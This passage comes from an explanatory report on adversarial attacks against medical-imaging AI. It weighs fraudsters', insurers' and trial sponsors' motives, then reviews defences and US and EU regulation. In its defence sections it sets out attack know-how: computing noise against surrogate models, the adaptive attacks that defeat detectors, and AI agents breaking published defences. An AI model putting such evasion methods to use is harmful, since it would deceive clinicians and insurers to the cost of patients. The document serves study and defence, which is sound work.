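Insurers also use software to judge whether an X-ray supports the proposed treatment. Another Pearl product rates claims as strong, moderate or weak from the scans. Anthem's *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing* announced that the insurer would match X-rays and dentists' notes against its rules, with people able to intervene. Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform* describes a product that automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines. InsuranceNewsNet's *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy* reports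 that a program in Michigan has screened live claims since 2023 and sends doubtful ones to clinicians. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell or use the software, so they are better evidence that the checks exist than that the checks work well.

Automatic approval is the feature most useful to a fraudster, because the insurer may pay before anyone looks at the image. Adversarial noise would then need to escape notice only if the claim were later audited. But a dishonest dentist could more simply draw decay on the patient's own X-ray. Davis notes that Pearl's software, as the company described it to the magazine, caught identical images and was not designed to find altered ones.

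Fraudsters would therefore have reason to use adversarial noise in dental insurance first, but the recorded dental frauds involve reused pictures, a crude edit and a drill. Insurers may have missed cases that used noise because they were not looking for them.

#### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

The evidence from Medicare is weaker. Its pilot programme, WISeR, began in six states in January 2026, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue it until the end of 2031. Technology companies decide in advance whether procedures such as knee arthroscopy, nerve stimulation and, in some states, skin substitutes meet Medicare's rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* asks providers for "relevant lab or imaging results" where needed, but does not say that AI examines the images. The AI could process only the radiologist's written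 report.

The rules would suit a provider who could fool the software. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible but requires a clinician to review every refusal, so a person might never see a false approval. Providers can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which resembles the repeated attempts an attacker needs when he can't see inside a model. But each attempt carries the provider's name and can take days, and any refusal comes from a clinician instead of directly from the software.

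CMS also plans to exempt providers from most further reviews if their requests are consistently approved. A fraudster willing to wait could earn the exemption with honest requests, then submit fraudulent ones that mostly wouldn't be reviewed by software.

Getting past these reviews could be valuable. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a *JAMA* study of the programme's first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%.

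In the 2026 prosecutions over wound grafts, some defendants allegedly covered areas far larger than the wound, which a photograph could reveal. If reviewers began to assess such photographs with AI, providers would have a reason to alter them. But CMS has already made this fraud less profitable without examining any photographs. From January 2026, it cut Medicare's payment for skin substitutes, which include these grafts, to $127 per square centimetre. The company in the Arizona case had charged up to $1,450.

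### Comparing the expected gains

An invented example shows when noise would beat simpler methods. Suppose a dermatologist makes 200 false claims a year for removing harmless moles, at $500 each. His expected gain is:

gain = (claims × payment × share paid) − set-up cost − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

If the insurer pays every claim, he receives $100,000. Assume that being caught costs him $500,000 in fines, repayments and lost income, and that his billing pattern alone gives him a 5% chance of being caught each year. A false code costs nothing to prepare. Collecting other people's melanoma photographs costs $1,000, and building a surrogate model and computing the adversarial noise costs $20,000.

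The mole classifier built by Finlayson and colleagues gives rough success rates: it misclassified about 12% of unaltered images and 62% of images with noise computed on a surrogate model. We assume that these rates apply to harmless moles and that the classifier recognises 88% of real melanomas. We also assume that an identity check stops 90% of swapped photographs and raises the fraudster's chance of being caught to 50%.

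| What the insurer does | False code with an honest photograph | Swapped photograph | Calculated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on the code alone | $75,000 | $74,000 | $55,000 |
| Runs the photograph through a model | −$13,000 | $62,000 | $17,000 |
| Runs the model and checks identity | −$13,000 | −$242,000 | $17,000 |

Noise is the best of the three methods only in the last row, where the profit is small. That profit disappears if the noise fools the model less than 45% of the time, which is plausible for an outsider whose surrogate model matches the target less closely.

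Invisibility matters a great deal in that row, because if visible noise raised the chance of being caught from 5% to 15%, the $17,000 gain would become a $33,000 loss.

Painting signs of cancer into a photograph of the patient's own mole could do better than adversarial noise. If the edited photograph cost $1,000 to prepare and worked as often as noise, it would bring in $36,000. But noise would be the better choice if the mismatch between the picture and the real mole raised the chance of being caught by more than 3.8 percentage points. A cheap packaged tool for computing noise would also remove most of its extra cost.

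The amounts are arbitrary, but the order in the first row is not, because nobody has a reason to alter images that the insurer doesn't examine.

### Payers

An insurer saves money whenever a patient goes without treatment it would have had to cover. It may hold the images and run the model, so it would not have to break into a system to alter them. In the eye-surgery example from Finlayson and colleagues, the insurer also had to accept the model's answer.

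Outside that situation, the insurer has easier ways to save. If it controls the model, it can raise the threshold for approval, which affects every claim at once. It can also ask for more paperwork or answer slowly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of WISeR's six contractors in early 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Government Accountability Office found that the contractors' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim." That gives them a reason to refuse requests, although they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS can penalise them for inappropriate denials.

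The letters do not show that any contractor deliberately refused care to make money. That ambiguity would help a contractor that did, because a backlog can also result from incompetence. A calculated perturbation in an image, however, is evidence of intent, and the doctor who took the picture still has the original to compare it with.

An insurer would gain from adding adversarial noise to images mainly if a third party supplied the model and did not let the insurer change its settings. A regulator who looked at the stored image without comparing it with the doctor's copy would then not see the noise.

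### Businesses that depend on referrals

A suspicious chest X-ray can justify a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which bring in more money than the X-ray. A company that screens patients and also sells the follow-up tests therefore gains from false alarms. If it runs the screening software, it can lower the threshold to flag more people. Adversarial noise would be useful to it only if an independent company read the images.

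Paying for referrals is more direct, because a kickback influences the doctor who orders the test and nobody has to fool a program. The Justice Department's *Five Ophthalmology Practices Agree to Pay Nearly $6M* describes allegations that five Florida eye practices billed for ultrasound scans of blood vessels in the brain under a kickback arrangement with a testing company. But a kickback leaves a trail of payments and requires an accomplice who may later cooperate with investigators, as all five practices agreed to do. Someone who perturbed images alone would avoid the risk of an accomplice cooperating.

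A health organisation can also gain from fewer referrals. One that receives a fixed sum per patient saves money if fewer people are sent to specialists, and a public service can shorten a long waiting list by referring fewer patients. Where software can send a patient home without a clinician looking at the image, as DERM can for moles in some parts of the NHS, a higher threshold for suspicion would shorten the list immediately but miss more cancers.

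A manager who can change the software's threshold does not need to alter thousands of photographs. Someone without that authority might instead classify referrals as less urgent or delay appointments. Adding noise to the photographs could hide the policy from an inspector who checked only the software's settings. But the missed cancers would eventually appear, and anyone who reran the program on the original photographs would get different results.

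### Patients and insurance claimants

A patient may want triage software to rate his problem as more serious than it is so that he gets an earlier appointment. He could add noise to a photograph he sends from his phone, but normally not to a hospital scan, because he doesn't handle the scan before it reaches the software.

A patient who wants to see a doctor can describe worse symptoms much more easily than alter an image. The doctor will then examine the real mole or injury, so an altered image has to work only once, and it matters little if someone later notices it was odd. A frightened patient whom the software has wrongly classed as low-risk might see the deception as a workaround.

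Claimants on disability or life insurance could gain far more. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a person could add a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan and claim for the injury. They point out that the payout can be large and that nobody else gets hurt. Some patients have access to the files because they carry their scans between hospitals on discs. Mirsky and colleagues also think a small clinic would be a much easier target for a fraudster than a hospital.

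Adversarial noise would be of little use in a false claim for a spinal injury, because a doctor assessing the claim would still see a healthy spine. The claimant needs a convincing picture of an injury, and could use somebody else's scan or generate one that a radiologist might accept. Noise would become useful if an insurer paid injury claims based only on a program's reading of the scan.

People could also falsify medical images before computers. DrBicuspid's *Study*, an article about tampering with dental X-rays, describes a hypothetical patient who sues a dentist and shows the court an edited image. Allan Farman, a professor of dental radiology, told the publication that even simply changing the exposure could alter the apparent disease on film, so he did not consider tampering a problem particular to digital images.

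### Companies testing a drug

A company running a drug trial could gain more from one successful manipulation than a dermatologist could in a lifetime. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median revenue for cancer drugs reaches $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

Many cancer trials use scans to measure their endpoint, the result used to judge whether a drug works, such as how much tumours shrink. Under RECIST, the usual rules for solid tumours, a reader chooses up to five tumours on the first scan and adds up their diameters. A fall of at least 30% in the total counts as a partial response. If the total starts at 100 mm, a later total of 70 mm is a partial response but 71 mm is not, so a 1 mm error can change how a patient counts in the results.

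Radiologists normally make these measurements, often with software. In many trials run to win approval, independent radiologists at a specialist contractor read the scans again without knowing which treatment each patient received. Noise that makes a program mismeasure a tumour would not change where a radiologist sees the tumour's edge, so it would help the company only if regulators accepted an algorithm's measurement as the endpoint.

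In a trial with a comparison group, the company would also have to know whose post-treatment scans to add noise to. If it altered everyone's, the tumours would appear to shrink in both groups and the drug would look no better. A double-blind trial is designed to conceal who received the drug. The attack is easier in a trial where everybody receives it.

Sponsors have other ways to influence a result, such as choosing a favourable endpoint or excluding patients who do badly, but regulators can look for these in the trial's plan and records. Adversarial noise might survive a visual check of the images, and computing it would cost little compared with the money at stake. Invisibility is more useful to a sponsor than to almost any other attacker, because trial scans may remain available for inspection for years. However, a radiologist who measured the same tumours by hand would get the true size,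 and a gap between the manual and automated results across many patients would be hard to explain.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that some people might be tempted to "adjust" borderline results even for a product that could save lives.

### Criminals and hostile states

Outsiders have to gain access before they can alter anything. In their authorised test at a working hospital, published in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues connected a device to the radiology network and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way from the CT scanner. Both copies of the scan crossed the network in readable form, although one used a protocol that should have encrypted it. Within ten minutes they had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

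They reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier. Their enquiries suggested that hospitals do not commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because old equipment can't handle encryption. The test shows that an intruder could have reached scans on at least one real hospital network before a radiologist saw them, but one hospital is too few to show how often such an intrusion would succeed.

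Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 servers for medical images and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, so an attacker may not need to enter the hospital. That search and the 2020 CybelAngel investigation are too old to show how many servers are exposed now. An exposed server may still require a password, so the counts do not show how many hospitals have scans that anyone could alter. A report that Mirsky and colleagues cite attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders, who may not need an exposed server.

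#### Extortion

Criminals who get into a hospital's network can already profit from ransomware, which locks the hospital's files until it pays. Staff notice immediately because they can't work. Mirsky and colleagues describe an alternative in which the attacker secretly alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. This could badly frighten a hospital, which might have to recheck or repeat thousands of examinations while patients waited for treatment.

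An extortionist's threat depends on altering what doctors see. If the extortionist had only added noise that misleads the AI, the hospital could switch off the software and have radiologists reread the same scans, which would take time but would not require new scans. The extortionist also needs the hospital to believe the threat, which probably means identifying at least one altered image. Investigators could then look for the same changes in other images. Ransomware avoids these difficulties because the damage is obvious and stops work across the hospital.

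#### Harm to one person

A state or a personal enemy might want to harm one patient instead of making money. In an example by Mirsky and colleagues, an attacker adds cancer to a political candidate's scan to make the candidate withdraw from an election. The attack might succeed even if doctors never operate, since months of follow-up scans could end a campaign.

Adversarial noise would not lead a radiologist to diagnose a tumour in an election candidate's scan. A fake tumour added to the scan might, and it would need to go undetected in further tests only until the candidate stepped down. An attacker who cared only about the election could instead steal and publish a genuine medical record, or circulate a fabricated scan without entering the hospital. The candidate could rebut a fabricated scan by having another examination, whereas a tumour added to the hospital's own file would first have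 to deceive the candidate's doctors.

An attacker who wants to hide a disease with noise would have the best chance where software clears normal scans automatically. Even there, whether the noise was visible might matter only if the patient later became ill and someone checked the original image to find out why the software missed the disease.

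## How far technical defences work

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. In the invented example of the dishonest dermatologist, adversarial noise became unprofitable once it fooled the insurer's model less than 45% of the time. Developers can try to reach that point by training the model to withstand noise or by adding a program to detect it. They can also have the camera or scanner digitally sign each image so that later changes can be detected, or keep the model's design secret so that a surrogate is harder to build.

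### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues, who introduced the PGD attack, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation δ, within the limit ε, that maximises the loss L for an image x with the label y. The developer then looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so developers usually run a few steps of PGD on each image, adjust the weights, and compute new attacks against the adjusted model.

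Adversarial training needs new attacks computed as the model trains. Balli and colleagues used a model that looks for faint objects in CT scans of a plastic test block. They first retrained it on altered images made against its previous version, which brought no benefit. They then computed attacks during training and gave clean and altered images equal weight, which made the model much harder to fool.

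They tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Before adversarial training, the attack changed the model's rating of whether an object was present 52% of the time, and misled it about the object's location 55% of the time. After the model was trained against attacks on the rating, the attack changed the rating 7% of the time. The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 13% "when including localization-specific training". The detailed results suggest that this is another success rate against the rating, for a model trained against both kinds of attack, and not the success rate against location. The detailed results don't clearly show how often the Carlini-Wagner attack on location still worked.

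The 7% may also overstate the defence's strength. Bortsova and colleagues cite a standard check that a repeated attack with full access should beat a one-step attack. On the undefended CT model, the repeated attack succeeded 52% of the time, while the one-step attack peaked at about 75%, so the repeated attack may not have been at full strength. Against the trained model, the one-step attack almost never worked at limits up to about 0.01, but it succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1.

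Defences generally become less effective as the permitted change to the image grows. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a 2026 paper on everyday photographs, reports a model that classified 92% of clean images correctly, 67% when each pixel could change by 4 grey levels out of 255, and 43% at 8 levels.

#### The cost on clean images

Adversarial training usually reduces performance on clean scans, according to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), but Balli and colleagues found no significant loss. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues measured a loss of 2 to 12 percentage points on five collections of medical images. On tissue slides, accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. Under attacks of up to 4 grey levels, the adversarially trained models kept an accuracy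 of 57% to 74%, while the ordinary models fell to almost zero.

Another of their experiments helps explain the loss. They added noise to each image that made a model give it a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis, labelled the image with that diagnosis, and trained a new model on the results. A radiologist would have thought every image was mislabelled. Yet the new model reached 82% accuracy on genuine chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. It could only have learned from the faint patterns in the noise, so those patterns must carry real information about disease. A model that learns to ignore them becomes harder to fool but loses that information. A plastic test block may contain few such patterns, which could be why Balli's model lost nothing.

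If every error is equally harmful, attacks would have to make up roughly 14% to 18% of the tissue images before the trained model made fewer errors overall. With a loss of only 2 points, about 3% would be enough. Hospitals are very unlikely to face attacks at either rate, though an insurer might. Under attack, the trained models have error rates of 26% to 43%, so the dermatologist would not profit from adding noise even if he had the weights. But Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so the figures may not apply to full-size photographs.

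Hospitals may also want such a model because it often works better on poor-quality images. When the researchers blurred the test images, changed their contrast or degraded them in other ways, the trained models did better on four of the five collections. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, accuracy was 61% instead of 28%.

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the kind of change its developer used in training. A visible patch or a rotated photograph exceeds the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. Adversarial training also gives no protection against a tumour painted into an image.

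### Detectors

A detector is a second program that checks for altered images before anyone relies on the diagnosis. It can often detect them because noise that changes the diagnostic network's answer also has to change the network's internal values a great deal.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, show why for a model with two possible answers. Just before its final scores, the network holds a list of values called activations. Activation i has one weight for "healthy", w₀, and another for "diseased", w₁. When an attacker pushes a healthy image towards "diseased", the attack pushes that activation in proportion to:

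(1 − p₁)(w₁ − w₀)

Here p₁ is the model's current predicted probability of disease. The first bracket is always positive and the weights don't change, so the attack pushes each activation in the same direction at every step. After many steps, the activations reach values that real images rarely produce.

Ma and colleagues relied on this trace when they called medical attacks easy to detect. One of their detectors measured how close an image's activations were to those of normal images with the same diagnosis. For every attack on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of moles, its AUC was above 0.99, meaning it had a more than 99% chance of rating a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Another type of detector, trained on a single kind of attack, recognised the other kinds perfectly. But the attacks in these tests were not designed to avoid detection, and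 Ma and colleagues warned that better attacks might produce activations that look normal.

Yao and colleagues built such an attack. They modelled the statistics of normal images' activations in each layer, then penalised the attack when its images' activations departed from that model. The table shows its effect on chest X-rays when each pixel can change by at most one of 256 grey levels.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary PGD attack | AUC, attack that hides its traces |
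|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Ma and colleagues had used the first two types. The hidden attack still fooled the diagnostic model 91% of the time. An AUC of 0.00 means the detector scored the altered images as more normal than the real ones. A hospital could respond by flagging images that look too normal, but the attacker could then adjust again. The attacker in this experiment had the diagnostic model's weights but did not know which detector was in use.

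Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* that very faint noise can also escape detection, although it fools the diagnostic model less often. They measured the percentage of images classified correctly when using a detector, adversarial training or both, on a set of cancer images, half of which had been attacked.

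| Images | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Mammograms | 50.2 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| Brain MRI | 50.0 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 80.0 |

Joel and colleagues conclude that combining the two defences may be more secure than using either alone, but the combination was the best choice only for CT. The detector's scores also exclude the attacked images it correctly rejected, which a clinician would still have to read.

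#### A detector that adds noise of its own

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a simpler method for radiology. Their program runs the diagnostic model on an image, adds random noise, and runs the model again. Random noise barely affects the answer for a clean image, but it can disrupt the precise pattern of an attack and send the answer back towards the original diagnosis. The program repeats the test eight times, takes the median, and flags the image if the prediction moves by more than a set threshold. Across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, the program caught an average of 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images.

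The paper cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed to get past this particular defence, as one of the method's strengths, but Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try to make one. Their tests also favoured the detector, because each repeated attack stopped as soon as the model's output changed, whereas a real attacker could keep going. Stopping there leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back.

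An older detector based on the same idea has already failed against an adaptive attack. Roth and colleagues published it in 2019 for everyday photographs, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, altered each image until the model's scores matched those for a real image of another class. The detector then caught only 17%. They went on to include the detector's noise in the calculation:

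minimise over x′ the average over η of ‖ z(x′ + η) − z(xₜ) ‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, η is random noise, z is the model's list of scores, and xₜ is a real image of the class the attacker wants. Because the attack averages over many samples of noise, it finds an image that the classifier still gets wrong when the detector adds more noise. The classifier misclassified every altered image, and the detector caught none of them.

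Nobody appears to have tried this kind of adaptive attack on the radiology detector, and a method that works on photographs might work less well on X-rays. Still, the radiology models produce only one score, so the attacker would have less to match. No experiment supports the claim that an adaptive attack is impossible, and the closest precedent is evidence against it.

Defences outside medical imaging also have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) described how to bypass ten detection methods. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) argues that a detector able to withstand every attack would be a huge breakthrough in building robust classifiers, so claims of one deserve suspicion.

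Some detectors have held up better. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks lowered its detector's detection rate from nearly 100% to 85% at worst. Again, the detector's own designers ran these tests.

Adapting an attack used to require an expert, which would have protected insurers from most dishonest doctors, but AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had agents attack published defences without human help, and the strongest combination broke 37% of the real-world defences. Newer models would probably break more.

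Even when attackers don't know about a detector, its usefulness depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one in 20 photographs sent to an insurer carries adversarial noise. At the rates measured for the radiology detector, 1,000 photographs would produce about 47 correct alarms and 29 false ones, which an auditor could easily check. A hospital where one scan in 100,000 is an attack would get about 3,000 false alarms for every attack, and staff would soon ignore them.

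### Hashes and signatures

A hash can reveal that a file has changed even if nobody recognises the attack. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns a file containing a single black pixel, stored as 0, into a 64-character code that begins 6e340b9c. If the pixel changes to 1, the difference is invisible, but the code now begins 4bf5122f. A scan with millions of pixels also gets a 64-character code, and changing any pixel changes the code just as completely. Making the noise fainter or knowing how the hash works therefore doesn't help the attacker.

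A hash sent with the image is not enough on its own, because whoever alters the image can compute a new hash. A digital signature prevents this. The camera signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A example with small numbers shows how the signature method RSA can reveal that a photograph has been altered. Suppose the photograph's hash is 4, the camera's private number is 7, and its public numbers are 3 and 33. The camera raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The insurer raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a dermatologist alters the photograph and its hash becomes 5, the numbers no longer match, and he can't make a new signature without the 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long so that nobody can feasibly work out the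 private number from the public ones.

Signatures are most useful against changes made after the image leaves the camera or scanner.

| What the attacker does | Does the device's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Adds noise to a scan on its way to the AI software | Yes, if the software checks |
| Paints a tumour into a scan stored in the PACS | Yes |
| Edits a photograph before sending it to the insurer | Yes, if the insurer requires the camera's signature |
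| Sticks an adversarial patch on the lens | No |
| Takes several photographs and sends the one that scores highest | No |
| Photographs another patient's mole | No |
| Alters the image before the device signs it | No |

The last row includes a dishonest signer. If the clinic's own computer signs the photographs, a doctor who controls it can add noise before signing and still get a valid signature. An intruder could do the same on a poorly protected machine, such as the Windows 7 computer supplied with one retinal camera. Signing inside the camera or scanner is safer, but it can't show whether the scene in front of the lens was manipulated.

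Recipients also have to reject images without a valid signature, or an attacker could remove the signature. Routine compression changes a scan's pixels and any hash computed from them, so the original signature no longer matches. The hospital therefore has to keep the signed original or have a trusted program sign each new version.

The DICOM standard already allows a file to carry digital signatures. It is unclear how many hospitals use them, but the limited evidence suggests that their use is not routine. Mirsky and colleagues believed that hospitals commonly leave scans unencrypted on their internal networks. Encryption is a separate protection, but hospitals that do without it seem unlikely to have adopted signatures. In March 2026, RSNA was still recommending signatures as a solution, to be attached automatically at capture and linked to the technologist who takes the image.

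#### Watermarks

The same press release recommends invisible watermarks, which hide information about an image's owner or origin in the pixels. Unlike a signature stored beside the image, a watermark can remain when someone copies only the image. A watermark could also label an AI generator's output as artificial.

A watermark designed to survive ordinary editing may also survive adversarial noise, so finding it intact would not prove that the image is unaltered. A forger can also choose a generator that adds no watermark. Watermarks also change the pixels slightly, so developers would have to check that they don't affect the diagnosis.

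### Keeping the design secret

Attackers without access to a model design their attack on a surrogate, and the attack works less well when the surrogate differs from the target. Bortsova and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the network's architecture, starting weights and training data details secret if users have both a motive and an opportunity to manipulate images. They also suggest relying less on public images, standard architectures and pre-training, but only alongside other defences and only if this does not significantly reduce performance.

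In their own results, giving up pre-training made the retinal model less accurate on clean images, which would affect every patient even without an attack. It also made the tissue model easier to fool with a closely matched surrogate. Training on private images looks like the better choice, since it makes the surrogate less accurate without necessarily making the product worse.

Secrecy doesn't protect against an employee who leaks the weights, and it gives limited protection against someone who can send the model thousands of test images. It also makes mistakes harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues could examine all thirteen defences closely because the designers had published their code or supplied it on request. If the code had been secret, hospitals and insurers might have kept trusting defences that didn't work.

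Bortsova and colleagues want developers to disclose how they evaluated a system and on what data, so that others can judge whether it is safe. But they would not publish the details of private tests of a closed product's resistance to attack. A hospital would then have to take the developer's word that the product resists attacks, unless an independent organisation ran the tests with full access to the model and its defences.

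## What regulators and professional bodies require or propose

Regulators have had to decide whether to write rules against adversarial examples before anyone has documented a real medical attack. Finlayson and colleagues, in *Science*, compared this choice with one faced by the designers of the early internet, who kept the network simple and left many problems for its users to solve later, an approach called the "procrastination principle". Acting early in medicine could produce systems that are harder to fool. It could also delay useful software and commit regulators to "inaccurate threat models", meaning wrong guesses about who will attack and how.

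Finlayson and colleagues opposed keeping vulnerable algorithms off the market until developers had made them resilient. That could take a long time, because a defence has to stop every attack, and patients would go without the software's benefits in the meantime.

American hospital laboratories already follow federal quality rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), and the article proposes, as a smaller step, extending these rules to cover tampering. The hospital would store a hash of each image when it is captured, and investigators could later compare that hash with a hash of the file the algorithm received.

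The article describes the extension as easy, but CLIA applies to laboratories that test material taken from the human body. It therefore covers a slide of tumour tissue but not the images that Finlayson and colleagues attacked, which were X-rays, retinal photographs and dermatologists' pictures of moles. Hospitals would also need systems that could store the hashes securely.

Later research suggests that the worry about wrong threat models was sensible. A rule written in 2019 would probably have focused on pixel noise, and would have missed both instructions hidden in images and edits made with commercial image generators. The hash proposal is less vulnerable to this problem because a hash reveals any change to the file after capture, however it was made.

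### The objections to hashing and to waiting

Slee objects that hashes would block honest workarounds as well as fraud. He also argues that if a hospital or insurer checks every input, it will judge doctors by how accurately they enter data instead of how well they solve problems. Doctors, he says, would lose skills and a means of resisting insurers that try to pay less.

Doctors could still openly disagree with the software, so how much discretion they lose depends on whether the insurer offers a quick appeal to a person. Most of Slee's criticism would be fair if a rule required hashes without also requiring such an appeal.

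Slee also objects to hospitals installing software now and working out how to govern it later, because they don't know what the software will cost. He compares this to taking on debt, and says it makes the machine look cheaper than the doctor, which mainly benefits the company selling it. For example, a later rule that radiologists must first read each scan unaided would remove most of the time that the software saved in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues.

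Slee overstates the article's position when he describes procrastination as one of its two recommendations. Finlayson and colleagues present it as one side of a difficult question and then recommend some short-term steps. But they don't estimate what those steps would cost or say who would pay, so Slee's complaint about hidden costs still applies to the steps.

### United States law and guidance

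In December 2022, Congress added section 524B, which addresses the cybersecurity of medical devices in general, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the FDA regulates devices. The section applies to most imaging AI because it covers any "cyber device", defined as a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

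Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required a company seeking authorisation for a cyber device to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale and a list of the device's software components. The company must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and failing to do so violates the Act. Section 524B does not mention manipulated images or machine learning. The three autonomous eye programs, IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, were first authorised before it took effect.

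The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, gives advice on complying. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA revised the previous year's version partly to match its new quality-system rules. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation.

#### An adversary on the hospital network

FDA recommends that every application include a threat model covering the whole system around the device, including the hospital's network. It says manufacturers should assume that an adversary controls that network and can "alter, drop, and replay packets", the small units in which data travels. This assumption covers an intruder who changes scans on their way from the PACS to the AI software.

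The FDA considers the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident impossible to calculate from past data, so it wants manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, even if no such attack has ever happened. Manufacturers may assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment that holds for the life of the device. If a hired tester can exploit a weakness today, the FDA expects real attackers to become more able to do so as the device ages.

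Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer could not dismiss adversarial noise just because nobody has confirmed a case. In the calculation by Raff and colleagues, by contrast, a defence is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent enough. The FDA's approach doesn't require an estimate of that frequency, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a manufacturer should give up for a more robust model.

Manufacturers should also describe how they would prevent or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together. A universal perturbation added to every passing scan would raise the same concern.

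#### What the FDA recommends about inputs

The guidance treats manipulated inputs mostly as a general software problem. FDA lists "Code, Data, and Execution Integrity" among the security controls it expects, and advises that devices verify that incoming data has not changed in transit and has the expected format and range. It also recommends testing devices with malformed and unexpected inputs.

A scan with adversarial noise is still a valid DICOM file in which every pixel has a plausible brightness, so it would pass a check of format and range. The integrity check could catch the noise, but only if someone added it after the scanner signed the image. A manufacturer could therefore follow the advice on malformed inputs without measuring how its model performs under a PGD attack.

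FDA wants the list of software components to cover open-source and purchased software, and regards it as a way of informing users about risks. If a manufacturer includes the pre-trained network on which it built the product, hospitals can find out whether several of their products share a weakness. But an attacker who obtains the list also learns which network to download as a surrogate. Listing the network therefore conflicts with the advice of Bortsova and colleagues to keep such details secret.

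#### The unfinished guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes what manufacturers should submit about an AI device and how they should manage its risks from design to retirement. Its cybersecurity section includes adversarial examples among the threats to AI under the name "model evasion", which it describes as crafting or modifying inputs to make a model give a wrong classification.

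The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and marks it "Not for implementation". In an earlier agenda, the agency put finishing it on a B-list of lower-priority documents. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version will still contain recommendations, not legal duties.

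The same list of priorities includes new draft guidance on generative AI. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI on 18 August, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Products that combine images and language will also need tests for instructions hidden in images.

### The European Union names the attack but has delayed the duty

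The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all sectors, is unusual in naming adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

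The phrase "where appropriate" leaves much undecided. The Act sets no limit on perturbation size, no minimum accuracy under attack and no list of attacks to test against. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but European bodies were late in preparing them.

#### Which date applies to medical devices

Legislators gave that lateness as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties when they amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It sets two new dates for these duties because the Act has two routes to high-risk status.

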